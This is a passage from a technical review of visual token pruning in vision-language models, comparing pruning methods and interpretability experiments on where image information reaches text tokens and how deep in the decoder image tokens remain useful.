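The designed methods have a small advantage over random selection on ScienceQA, where questions can mostly be answered without the image, and a large one on POPE, where a question may concern a small object. The gap between designed methods also widens as they keep fewer tokens. With 128 tokens, DivPrune keeps 96.6% of the full performance and CoRePruner keeps 99.3%. With 32 tokens, they keep 89.7% and 95.0%.

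When a model has to read text, the choice of tokens matters even at moderate pruning ratios. In UniPruneBench, unpruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.3 on OCRBench. With a third of the tokens left, DivPrune scored 65.4, random pruning before the decoder 54.9 and FastV 50.5. With a ninth left, the scores were 40.8, 31.7 and 18.9. Random pruning was thus much worse than DivPrune at both ratios, but better than FastV's attention ranking.

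On LLaVA-1.5-7B, selecting tokens by attention worked somewhat better than random selection for questions about text in images. With 144 tokens left, Wen and colleagues measured TextVQA scores of 53.6 for FastV, 54.9 for SparseVLM and 51.7 for random pruning. Their prompts probably included machine-read text, because the unpruned model scored 58.2, compared with 45.9 in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* by Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025).

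Luan and colleagues kept FastV's attention scores but favoured the centre of the image and, after selecting each token, lowered the scores of tokens that were both near it and similar to it. Under heavy pruning, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's Nocaps score from 74.2 to 99.3, close to the unpruned 105.8. TextVQA rose only from 38.5 to 40.1 and DocVQA from 18.0 to 19.4, with DocVQA still well below its unpruned score of 28.1. Spreading out the selected tokens recovers the general content of the scene, but reading a line of small print requires many tokens from one place.

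Random pruning also does poorly on localization. With 77.8% of the tokens deleted, Wen and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's average over eight RefCOCO-type test sets fell from 57.8 to 23.2 with random pruning, 22.7 with pooling, 18.8 with FastV and 4.8 with SparseVLM. All the scores are multiples of 1/101, which suggests about 101 examples per test set. On the three RefCOCO sets alone, random pruning kept 42% of the original score. CDPruner, which weighs diversity by relevance to the question, kept 81% on RefCOCO at the same ratio when Wang, Ni and colleagues preserved the original position numbers. The comparison is loose because Wen and colleagues may have numbered the remaining tokens differently.

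According to Zhang, Yu and colleagues, selecting diverse image tokens without regard to the question is also not enough. They attribute this method's failures in fine-grained localization to "structural blindness".

The question should matter most when the model must search for something. In Visual Haystacks, the model must find which of several images contains a named object, then say whether that image also contains a second object. With three images and 77.8% of the tokens deleted, FastV scored 58.3 and random pruning 55.6. When Wen and colleagues ranked tokens by the attention of the last image token, which cannot reflect the question, the score was 55.8. FastV's leads are less than twice the reported margins of about 1.5 points, so they are only weak evidence that the text guided the selection.

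### Different selections, similar scores

If one particular set of tokens were essential, good methods should converge on it. Song and colleagues compared the tokens selected by encoder attention and by question-aware diversity on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in at least one.

| Benchmark | Attention, 64 tokens | Diversity, 64 tokens | Overlap at 64 | Overlap at 128 |
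|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 52.1 | 51.7 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| MMBench | 61.3 | 61.2 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| VQAv2 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GQA | 55.6 | 58.7 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

An overlap of 0.18 to 0.26 means the two methods shared only 20 to 26 of their 64 tokens. Two random selections would share about seven, so the methods agree on some tokens, but most of each selection is replaceable.

Attention rankings are also unstable for a single image. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) reports that a little noise can move FasterVLM's top-ranked token to about rank 300 of 576. Song and colleagues changed the padding colour, the resolution or the noise level and found that attention stayed steadier on meaningful regions than on the background. Deleting the tokens with the least stable attention did less harm than deleting those with the most stable.

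Different sets of tokens can produce similar scores while leading to different answers on individual questions. On GQA with 64 tokens, the diversity-only version of CoRePruner correctly answered 8.1% of all questions that the attention-only version did not, and the reverse was true for 5.3%. Two attention-only runs with different image perturbations disagreed on 2.4%.

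## Where image information passes to the text tokens

The transfer claim, that text tokens take up the image's information early, would explain why very different selections of image tokens can give similar scores. The control by Endo and colleagues, in which the deleted tokens never reached the decoder, is evidence against such a transfer in the first three layers of one model. But it doesn't show where text tokens do take up image information, or whether other models do so at the same depth. To find out, researchers interfere with the computation inside the decoder and measure the effect on the answer.

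### Storage, reading and use

The claim that a layer "processes" the image can mean several things. Suppose a model is given a photo of a red bus and has to name its colour.

- A token stores the colour at a given layer if one could recover "red" from its vector there.
- A text token reads the colour at the layer where attention carries it from an image token into the text token's vector.
- The model uses a stored colour if changing it in that token, at that layer, changes the answer.

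To show that image information passes to the text tokens early, a study needs evidence that the information reaches those tokens in early layers and that the model later uses their copy to produce the answer. Finding that image tokens encode a colour at layer 3 doesn't establish either point, because the colour may never reach the text tokens, or may reach them without affecting the answer.

### Three kinds of intervention

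Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, cuts the connection between two groups of tokens. For example, to stop question tokens from attending to image tokens, researchers add minus infinity to the corresponding attention scores before the softmax. Those attention weights become zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1. If the answer stays the same, the model can do without that connection. However, the model may normally use the connection and switch to another only when it is blocked.

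Activation patching copies vectors from one run of the model into another. In a typical experiment, two pictures share a question but have different answers. The software processes the first picture, replaces the vectors of some tokens at one layer with those from the second picture, and lets the remaining layers run. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect with a restoration score:

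(p_patched − p_first) / (p_second − p_first)

Each p is the probability the model gives to the second picture's answer in the patched run, the first picture's run or the second picture's run. If that answer is "left", and its probability is 0.02 with the first picture, 0.92 with the second and 0.47 after patching, the score is 0.5. A high score means the model uses what the patched tokens store at that layer. A low score is harder to interpret, because the unpatched tokens may hold a competing copy of the original answer.

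Head ablation disables single attention heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, found that disabling one head at a time reveals little. In 80% of their cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score, probably because other heads compensate. They therefore disabled a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times per photo, and fitted a linear model:

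predicted score = b + Σₕ θₕxₕ

Here xₕ is 1 if head h is intact and 0 if it is disabled, and θₕ estimates the head's contribution. In each model tested, the fit explained at least 77% of the variance on average. This method, called head attribution, locates the heads that carry image information, but a sum of separate contributions cannot represent heads that contribute only in combination.

### What blocking the first layers breaks

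Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used attention blocking in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) and described two stages of transfer. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, the question tokens receive global information about the image in one stage and information relevant to the question in the other. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel also used attention blocking in *What's in the Image?* (2024). According to Salazar and colleagues, that paper showed that text tokens hold global visual information from which the model can describe an image.

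The usual objection to such experiments is that blocking attention puts the decoder into a state that never occurred in training. If 60% of a question token's attention is on the image, blocking the image multiplies the token's other attention weights by 2.5. The answer may then get worse because the layer's output is abnormal, even if the token was getting no useful information from the image.

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, found that this does happen in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They compared ordinary blocking with "attention merging", which keeps the text tokens' total attention to the image the same but directs all of it to one image token. The table gives GQA scores. The unmodified model scores 62.0.

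| Layers changed | Attention to the image blocked | Attention merged onto one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.4 | 62.0 |
| 1–7 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| 9–15 | 51.7 | 49.4 |

In the first seven layers, merging removes nearly all the damage. It also hardly matters which image token receives the attention, since four choices for the first two layers scored between 61.6 and 62.0. In layers 9 to 15, merging makes the damage worse, so the text tokens must be getting specific content from specific places.

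Most of the damage from blocking the image in the shallow layers comes from the first layer. Blocking it there lowered the average over four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 72.6 to 65.2. Blocking it in layers 2 to 7, where the system prompt could absorb the attention instead, lowered the average only to 72.1. Fan and colleagues conclude that image tokens in shallow layers act as attention sinks and that their fusion with the text begins abruptly in the middle layers.

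This conclusion is slightly too strong. Because of the vision encoder, a single image token may carry a rough summary of the whole picture, which is what the first of the two stages is supposed to transfer. The results for layers 2 to 7 suggest that little of this transfer happens after layer 1, but they don't rule it out in layer 1. Some losses also don't show up in the GQA score. In a comparison where GQA was 61.5 after changes to layers 1 to 7, the score on MME's perception questions dropped from 1,508 to 1,411 and TextVQA from 58.2 to 56.8. These losses are small compared with those from changes to layers 9 to 15, where MME fell to 723.

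In the early layers, the text tokens seem to encode what the question is about. Fan and colleagues translated the final prompt token's vector into the nearest vocabulary words. For a question about how many cars were in the picture, this gave "number" by layer 10. Candidate answers such as "four" and "three" became prominent only over the following layers.

In the middle layers, image information passes to the text tokens from only a few image tokens. Blocking the 10% of image tokens that received the most attention in layers 9 to 15 lowered the GQA score to 54.1, while blocking the least attended 10% left it at 61.9. Fan and colleagues also selected image tokens by how much removing them changed the attention output of the final prompt token. This kept an average of about 10 of the 576 tokens after the selection layer and lowered the GQA score by 0.7 points.

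### Interventions closer to ordinary inputs

Researchers can also change the picture instead of blocking attention. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) used an image editor to alter only what a question asks about, such as by turning a red object green. They discarded about 10% of the edits after inspecting them by hand, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly for the original picture and incorrectly for the edited one. They then ran the model on the edited picture and patched in vectors from the original, one layer at a time.

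Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B on 12,647 yes/no questions from GQA. They conclude that both models interpret the image in layers 0 to 5, align it with the text in layers 6 to 15, and process the question text in later layers. Information about objects aligned with the text earlier (roughly layers 5 to 10) than information about attributes and relations (9 to 15).

The first of these ranges is evidence that the image tokens still store the information, though it is easy to mistake for early transfer. If restoring image tokens at layer 3 repairs the answer, later layers must still depend on those tokens, which suggests that transfer to the text tokens was not yet complete.

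The same study partly separates reading image information from making the final decision. At the last token of the prompt, the most influential attention step in LLaVA-1.5 came at layer 16 and the most influential feed-forward step at layer 18. In InstructBLIP, they came at layers 13 and 23. The attention outputs mostly resembled clues, such as "woman" or "ski", and the feed-forward outputs resembled "yes" or "no". The similar alignment range in InstructBLIP is a partial replication with a Q-Former, a connector very different from LLaVA's, but yes/no questions are a narrow basis for it.

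Kim and colleagues studied more models but only one task, naming the main object in a photo with one word. They tested ten models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families on photos that each model described correctly. Blocking causes abnormal attention, so they instead replaced the image's keys and values with averages over 100 other photos. An average of 100 photos is not a natural image either, but it disturbs the attention pattern less than removing the image does, because the text tokens still have image-like keys and values to attend to.

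The important heads were generally in the middle to late layers in all four families. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed almost nothing to the answer. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT had similar distributions of important heads, although LLaVA-NeXT uses tiling and up to five times as many image tokens. Kim and colleagues suggest that their shared language model partly determines which heads are important. If so, changing the language model may affect where image information passes to the text tokens more than changing the image resolution does.

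They also traced which text tokens receive the image information. LLaVA-1.5's prompt ends with "ASSISTANT:", which marks where the model's reply starts. When only three of this marker's tokens, including the colon, could receive image information through the important heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98% of the answer's score. With the same restriction to the corresponding tokens, the ten models kept between 82% and 99% of the score. The words of the question received no significant image information, which seems to contradict the finding of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues that image information passes through the question.

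### Two routes to the answer

Salazar and colleagues resolve much of this disagreement by comparing tasks. They distinguish a direct route, in which the final prompt token gets information from the image tokens, from a text-mediated route, in which the question tokens get the image information first and the final token then gets it from them. Working mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B, they compared recognizing an object, judging where one object is relative to another, and locating an object in the picture.

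One experiment replaced the question tokens' vectors at every layer with vectors from a second picture, leaving the image tokens unchanged. The question tokens then pointed to the answer for the second picture, while the image tokens still pointed to the answer for the original.

| Task | Answers following the question tokens, synthetic shapes | Answers following the question tokens, photographs |
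|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% | 3% |
| Relative position | 98% | 91% |
| Position in the picture | 0% | 90% |

For object recognition, image information thus takes the direct route, as Kim and colleagues found for a similar task. For relative position, it goes through the question. For absolute position, the route depends on the picture, possibly because the model must first find the right object among others in a photograph. The pattern was the same in Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B.

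The prompt can also change the route that image information takes. When the prompt listed the possible answers, patching the question tokens began to affect recognition as well, but rewording the question without a list made no difference. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore make text tokens look more important than they are when a user asks an open question.

The question tokens can hold a copy of an object's identity even when the model normally relies on the image tokens to answer. Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise and inserted question-token vectors from a run with the real picture. Qwen3-VL-4B then correctly named the object in 82% of the photographs it had recognized before, and scored at least 95% on the position tasks. The inserted vectors covered all layers, so the experiment doesn't show at which layer the copying happens.

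Because of these spare copies, blocking a connection can make it look unimportant when the model has just obtained the information by another route. This is the opposite of the problem caused by abnormal states. In Qwen3-VL-4B, blocking the final token's attention to the image changed recognition accuracy by at most 1.4 points, even though the patching evidence indicates that the model normally uses this connection. Blocking the same connection did lower performance in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, so the amount of rerouting seems to vary with the model or the set-up.

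The effects of blocking either step of the text-mediated route varied greatly across model families. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Salazar and colleagues blocked one step at all layers.

| Task and dataset | Blocked step | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic shapes | Image to question | 0.0 | 0.0 | −75.5 |
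| Recognition, synthetic shapes | Question to final token | 0.0 | 0.0 | −16.5 |
| Position, synthetic shapes | Image to question | 0.0 | 0.0 | −49.5 |
| Position, synthetic shapes | Question to final token | 0.0 | −9.0 | −47.2 |
| Position, COCO photographs | Image to question | −17.0 | −15.0 | −21.1 |
| Position, COCO photographs | Question to final token | −0.7 | −0.5 | −19.6 |

In all three tests, blocking the first step left LLaVA-1.5 within about a point of its score without any image, but the two newer models still answered the synthetic questions perfectly. Taken at face value, these results suggest that LLaVA-1.5 depends on the question tokens for image information, while the newer models can get it by other routes.

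At least two other explanations are possible. First, LLaVA-1.5 needs image tokens as an attention sink in its first layer, and blocking at all layers removes that sink. Second, Salazar and colleagues left special tokens unblocked and note that image information could flow through them. LLaVA-1.5's prompt has "ASSISTANT" as ordinary text, so image information may have fewer ways around the block. Repeating the test with merged attention, and treating role markers the same way in every model, would distinguish between these explanations.

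All the models compared here produce only text. Salazar and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting conclusions of studies that include *The Narrow Gate: Localized image-text communication in native multimodal models* by Serra, Ortu and colleagues. If native multimodal models pass image information through only a few positions, protecting those positions during pruning would matter more than choosing among the remaining image tokens.

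### Reading words in a picture

Reading writing in an image might require a different route through the model from recognizing an object. *Where Vision Becomes Text* compares how three model families do this kind of reading. It pairs 315 photographs that contain writing with copies from which an image editor has removed the writing, then takes the difference between the decoder's vectors for the two versions. From these differences, the study computes the main directions in which writing changes the vectors. It then removes those directions from the vectors at a chosen layer and measures how much worse the model reads.

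The most sensitive layers were 16 to 20 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B, 3 to 9 of 32 in Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, and 2 to 3 of 36 in InternVL3.5-4B. Changing a single layer caused losses of up to 70, 44 and 75 percentage points, respectively. The study attributes the later range in Qwen3-VL to the image features that this model adds in its first decoder layers. The other two models receive all image features at the input.

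The evidence for that explanation is weak. The most sensitive layer changed when the same directions were tested on other images. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it shifted to layer 30 on OCRBench and to layer 4 on infographics. In InternVL3.5, it shifted from layer 2 to layer 17 on infographics. The models also differ in their training and language models, as well as in where image features enter.

The results for InternVL3.5 are especially doubtful evidence of early transfer. Removing one direction at layer 2 also lowered the score on a spatial reasoning test from 69.2 to 25.0, so the intervention damaged much more than reading. Removing five directions in layers 19 to 22 lowered the reading score by 73 points but the spatial reasoning score only to 65.5. The middle layers are therefore at least as good a candidate as layer 2 for a stage specific to reading.

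The intervention also changes both image tokens and text tokens. If the image tokens lose the shape of the letters at layer 2, that information can't pass to the text tokens at layer 15. A sensitive early layer may therefore be where the image tokens encode writing, many layers before that information reaches the text tokens.

### How early is the transfer?

The next table converts the reported ranges into shares of each decoder's depth, measured from the start of the first layer to the end of the last. Fan and colleagues number layers from 1, and the other studies number them from 0.

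| Study | Model | What the range marks | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Blocking attention to the image does severe damage | 9–15 of 32 | 25–47% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B | Image and text information align | 6–15 of 32 | 19–50% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Peak attention and feed-forward effects at the last token | 16 and 18 of 32 | 50–59% |
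| Wang and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | Peak attention and feed-forward effects at the last token | 13 and 23 of 32 | 41–75% |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Leading heads in example photos | 14–20 of 32 | 44–66% |
| *Where Vision Becomes Text* | Qwen3-VL-4B | Reading of scene text is most sensitive | 16–20 of 36 | 44–58% |
| *Where Vision Becomes Text* | Phi-4-multimodal | Reading of scene text is most sensitive | 3–9 of 32 | 9–31% |
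| *Where Vision Becomes Text* | InternVL3.5-4B | Reading of scene text is most sensitive | 2–3 of 36 | 6–11% |

In LLaVA-1.5, three methods with different weaknesses place most of the transfer between about a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the decoder. This is consistent with the successful removal of all image tokens at layer 16 on easy benchmarks, although some heads still carry image information after that layer. But the transfer happens too late to explain why FastV works, since it deletes image tokens after layer 2, only 6% of the way through. The image tokens it keeps must still supply most of what the text needs in the middle layers.

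Evidence from other families is mostly consistent with this. Salazar and colleagues found that information about relative position moved to the question tokens at intermediate layers in Qwen3-VL-4B, and they found a similar sequence in InternVL3.5-4B. Kim and colleagues found no family in which the important heads were concentrated in the first layers. The early ranges for Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 come from the only method in the table that cannot distinguish storage from reading.

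Transfer in the middle layers also helps explain why attention is a poor guide to which tokens to keep after layer 2 and a better one later. When Kim and colleagues counted only attention from the important heads to the text tokens that receive image information, it correlated with the image tokens' measured contributions at 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. But how much attention a head gave the image had no significant relation to that head's importance. FastV averages attention over all heads at a layer where image information has barely begun to pass to the text tokens, so most of the attention it ranks by has little to do with the answer.

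## How deep in the decoder image tokens stay useful

In LLaVA-1.5, text tokens take up most of the image information they need between about a fifth and two-thirds of the way through the decoder. Deleting every image token after that should have little effect on accuracy, as Lin and colleagues found for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The withdrawal claim holds more widely only if other models also have a layer after which image tokens can be deleted, even on harder tasks, and if that layer comes early enough to save computation.

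### What one image token still contributes

The measure of token information that Wu and colleagues used to compare designed and random selection also shows how deep in the decoder image tokens stay useful. Suppose the probability of "red" is 0.45 when only one patch of the bus is kept after a given layer, and 0.40 when no image tokens are kept. That patch then has an information of 0.05 at that layer. Because the text tokens have already passed through the earlier layers with the whole image, the measure covers only what the patch can still add.

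Scoring each token on its own misses cases where tokens work together. If a street name spans two patches, neither may be enough to read it, so both score near zero even though together they determine the answer. Another method deletes one token from the full set and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. Wu and colleagues tried this at layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the resulting ranking was never better than the one from scoring tokens on their own, and worse at high pruning ratios. When neighbouring patches hold similar content, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

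The first token may also be unrepresentative of the whole answer. The first digit of a year, for example, is easy to guess. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on TextVQA, using the average probability of all the tokens in the correct answer. Information still declined in the deeper layers, although TextVQA answers are only a few words long.

A third limit is that the calculation requires the correct answer. Deleting the 75% of image tokens with the least information at layer 10 raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score above that of the unpruned model, by 27.8% on MME and 6.1% on TextVQA. Wu and colleagues think the deleted tokens had been distracting the model, but part of the gain must come from using the correct answers to choose which tokens to delete. Tokens that make a wrong answer more likely get negative scores, so they are deleted first.

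### The information horizon in three families

Even if every image token scores near zero on its own, the whole set might still matter, so Wu and colleagues also deleted all image tokens at each layer in turn to find the information horizon. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two measurements agreed. Average information was close to zero at layer 16 on MME and layer 24 on TextVQA, and deleting all image tokens at those layers barely changed the scores.

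They ran the deletion test on three general benchmarks (MME, ScienceQA and POPE) and three that involve reading text (TextVQA, OCRBench and OCR-VQA). They report results for InternVL3.5-8B on all of these except OCR-VQA.

| Model | Horizon, general questions | Share of depth | Horizon, reading text | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Layer 15–16 of 32 | 47–50% | Layer 24 of 32 | 75% |
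| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Layer 20 of 28 | 71% | Layer 27 of 28 | 96% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Layer 20 of 36 | 56% | Layer 34 of 36 | 94% |

If image tokens are removed at the layer where they stop being useful for reading text, LLaVA-1.5-7B can run a quarter of its layers without them, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B can run only one and InternVL3.5-8B only two. The claim that image tokens become redundant in late layers may still be true of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, but it has almost no practical value when these models read documents or signs.

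Wu and colleagues conclude that models with better vision use image tokens in deeper layers, but a comparison of three models that differ in almost every respect cannot establish this. A weak model may also reach its horizon early because it has less accuracy to lose. In these tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B stays below 40% on TextVQA and OCRBench, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches about 80%.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Fungible*, measured the horizon independently, using scores alone. If A₀ is the score with all image tokens and A(l) the score when they are deleted after layer l, the horizon at tolerance ε is

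h(ε) = the smallest l for which (A₀ − A(l)) / A₀ ≤ ε

They applied this to 12 benchmarks. The table gives the number of layers that need image tokens if the score may fall by at most 1%. (Fu and colleagues number layers from 0, so their layer 18 is the 19th.)

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest horizon | 11 (AI2D) | 17 (MME perception, MMBench, AI2D) |
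| Median | 19, or 59% | 22, or 79% |
| Latest horizon | 32 (ChartQA) | 28 (RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg) |

Image tokens stay useful until later layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B, most clearly in localization. On the RefCOCO benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B needs image tokens for 19 or 20 layers, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs them in every layer on two of the three, even at a tolerance of 5%. The answer format may contribute to this gap, because Qwen2.5-VL gives box coordinates in pixels and LLaVA-1.5 gives them as fractions rounded to two decimals.

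Image tokens can stop being useful within a single layer. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score drops a lot if the image tokens are removed after layer 13 (in Fu and colleagues' numbering), but by less than 1% if they are removed after layer 14. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues lost about ten points on POPE when they randomly chose the layer at which to withdraw the image tokens.

Some of the extreme values reflect the benchmarks more than the models. LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 88% of its AI2D score without any image, so a 5% drop in score could be a loss of about 40% of the image's contribution. An early horizon on AI2D is therefore weak evidence of early transfer. On ChartQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unpruned score is only 18.2 in *From Inheritance to Saturation* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), so a 1% tolerance allows a loss of less than 0.2 points, and a few questions can move the horizon to the last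 layer. But ChartQA and DocVQA also had late horizons at the looser tolerances, where a few questions matter less.

### What happens with a fixed cut-off

In *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested VTW with its original setting of K = 16 on three models and ten benchmarks. Each cell below gives the score with all image tokens, then the score with VTW. The last column gives the average relative score over all ten benchmarks.

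| Model | K as share of depth | POPE | MMBench | TextVQA | OCRBench | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 85.9 → 86.9 | 64.2 → 63.9 | 58.2 → 52.2 | 31.5 → 5.2 | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57% | 87.6 → 70.6 | 83.3 → 68.2 | 77.8 → 65.4 | 84.1 → 42.4 | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44% | 89.1 → 73.9 | 84.8 → 67.5 | 80.1 → 51.2 | 82.8 → 37.0 | 75.8% |

With VTW at layer 16, LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps its POPE and MMBench scores, as in the original paper, but almost completely loses the ability to read text on OCRBench. The original paper also tested text reading, as one part of MME, and there VTW lowered the score only from 140 to 137.5. MME asks yes/no questions, so the question can supply the word to look for, whereas OCRBench requires the model to produce the text itself. The text tokens at layer 16 evidently hold enough information for the model to confirm a word but not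 to write it out.

Both Qwen models lose heavily even on POPE. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the loss is consistent with the horizon at layer 20 that Wu and colleagues found for general questions. It is harder to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' finding that 17 layers with image tokens were enough for MMBench, because Luo and colleagues removed the tokens only a layer or two earlier and lost 15 points. Either the score rises very steeply at that depth, as it does on POPE in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or the two implementations differ, for example in how they number positions after the deletion.

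These failures are stronger evidence against withdrawing image tokens at a fixed layer than against withdrawing them at all. Lin and colleagues had warned that complex tasks may need the tokens for more layers, and their rule chooses the withdrawal layer, K, separately for each dataset. In their successful but undemanding tests on Qwen2-VL-2B, they withdrew the tokens at layer 18 of 28.

Wu and colleagues compared VTW with methods, such as DivPrune, that keep some image tokens in every layer. With an average of 192 tokens per layer, VTW kept 83.2% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance and DivPrune kept 97.6%. With an average of 64, VTW kept 59.3% and DivPrune kept 92.4%. The comparison puts VTW at a disadvantage because it must delete all 576 tokens after about layer 11 to average 192, and after about layer 4 to average 64. Both layers are well before the model's horizon.

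Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by combining the approaches. They used DivPrune to remove about half of the image tokens before the decoder. Then, near the end of the decoder, they removed either all the remaining image tokens or all but a random selection.

| Image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MME | TextVQA | DocVQA | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,313 | 85.4 | 94.9 | 88.5 |
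| 53%, then a random 25% from layer 25 | 2,302 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 83.3 |
| 53%, then none from layer 26 | 2,308 | 75.8 | 89.8 | 79.9 |

Removing all image tokens for roughly the last two of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers lowered its TextVQA score by 7 points, while keeping a random quarter of them avoided that loss. On MME, removing them all made no difference. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two methods scored about the same on TextVQA (56.0 with all image tokens removed at layer 21 and 55.9 with random pruning). So Qwen2.5-VL-7B still needs some image tokens in its last layers when the task involves reading text.

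Fu and colleagues' compression method, Varest, can delete all image tokens once measures of stability and confidence pass a threshold, so the depth of deletion varies by input. In their version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method deleted all image tokens for every POPE question, after 18.5 layers on average. It did so for 67% of DocVQA questions, after 25 layers, and for only 23% of RefCOCO questions. No benchmark score fell by more than 0.6 points, but the rule saved only 6% of the remaining image processing on DocVQA and 2% on RefCOCO. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also reports a modest saving, with up to 11% of the prompt's tokens removed across the decoder's layers and very little loss on reasoning tasks.

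### Tokens that need no more processing

Deleting an image token stops later layers from updating its vector and stops text tokens from attending to its keys and values. Researchers can instead freeze the token, which stops only the updates. The token then enters every later layer with the same vector, and text tokens can still attend to it.

A frozen vector can remain useful because each layer computes keys and values with its own matrices. One layer may extract the colour of a sign from the vector, and a later layer may extract the shape of a letter from the same vector.

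Updating the image tokens in the last layer cannot affect the answer, because the model produces its answer from the final text token. For this reason, *ShortV* (2025), which introduced a method for freezing image tokens in selected layers, gives the last layer's image updates a contribution of exactly zero. However, text tokens can still attend to the image tokens in that layer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B depends on this attention on RefCOCO+.

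Luo and colleagues measured the same separation in earlier layers. For each layer, they used derivatives to estimate how far the change in the image vectors moved the vector of the final prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5, the changes grew sharply after layer 24 while their effect on the final token kept shrinking. When they froze the image tokens after layer 24, the TextVQA score fell from 58.2 to 57.2 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and stayed level in Qwen3-VL-8B (80.0 and 80.1). On GQA, POPE and ScienceQA, neither model lost more than 0.8 points.

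### Image representations that settle early

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, studied how the image vectors change with depth in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used three measures:

- Matrix entropy is −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the image vectors, scaled to sum to 1. It is high when the vectors spread over many directions.
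- Intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many numbers one would need to describe the differences between nearby vectors.
- Trajectory curvature is the average angle between a token's update in one layer and its update in the next.

For image tokens, all three levelled off after a short adjustment in the early layers. For text tokens, they kept changing throughout the decoder.

Level curves do not prove that the content stays the same. If a layer rotated all the image vectors together, the entropy would not change, but later layers might not be able to use the vectors. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also combined the text tokens from one layer with the image tokens from an earlier one, and ran the rest of the decoder on this mixture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the captions kept almost the same meaning however far apart the two layers were. When the text tokens came from the earlier layer instead, the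 captions got steadily worse as the gap grew. The pattern was the same in LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B, and for short answers.

The swaps are most informative in the early and middle layers. Text tokens from a layer beyond the information horizon already contain the image information needed for the output, so almost any image vectors would do. Similarity of meaning is also a lenient measure for captions, since a caption can lose a detail and keep its gist. Ghosh and colleagues warn that "interchangeability does not imply redundancy". When they deleted the image tokens instead of swapping them, performance fell more for captions than for one-token answers, though it fell for both.

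In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why image tokens need so little processing. They compared image vectors with the vectors that the same language model produces for words in real sentences. Image vectors changed very little from layer to layer, and those at the decoder's input often resembled word vectors from around layers 8 to 16 more than those from the first layers. The connector seems to deliver image tokens in a form that text reaches only after several layers. Krojer and colleagues saw this in nine models they trained with a frozen encoder and decoder, and in six existing models from the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen families.

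If so, a decoder should also be able to skip image processing at the start. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that image tokens can bypass the first six layers with the same or slightly better general performance. *HiDrop* (2026) builds on this idea by adding the image tokens only when their fusion with the text begins, thinning them out in the middle layers, and deleting the rest at a fixed exit layer (layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). That exit would still be too early for ChartQA by Fu and colleagues' 1% standard.

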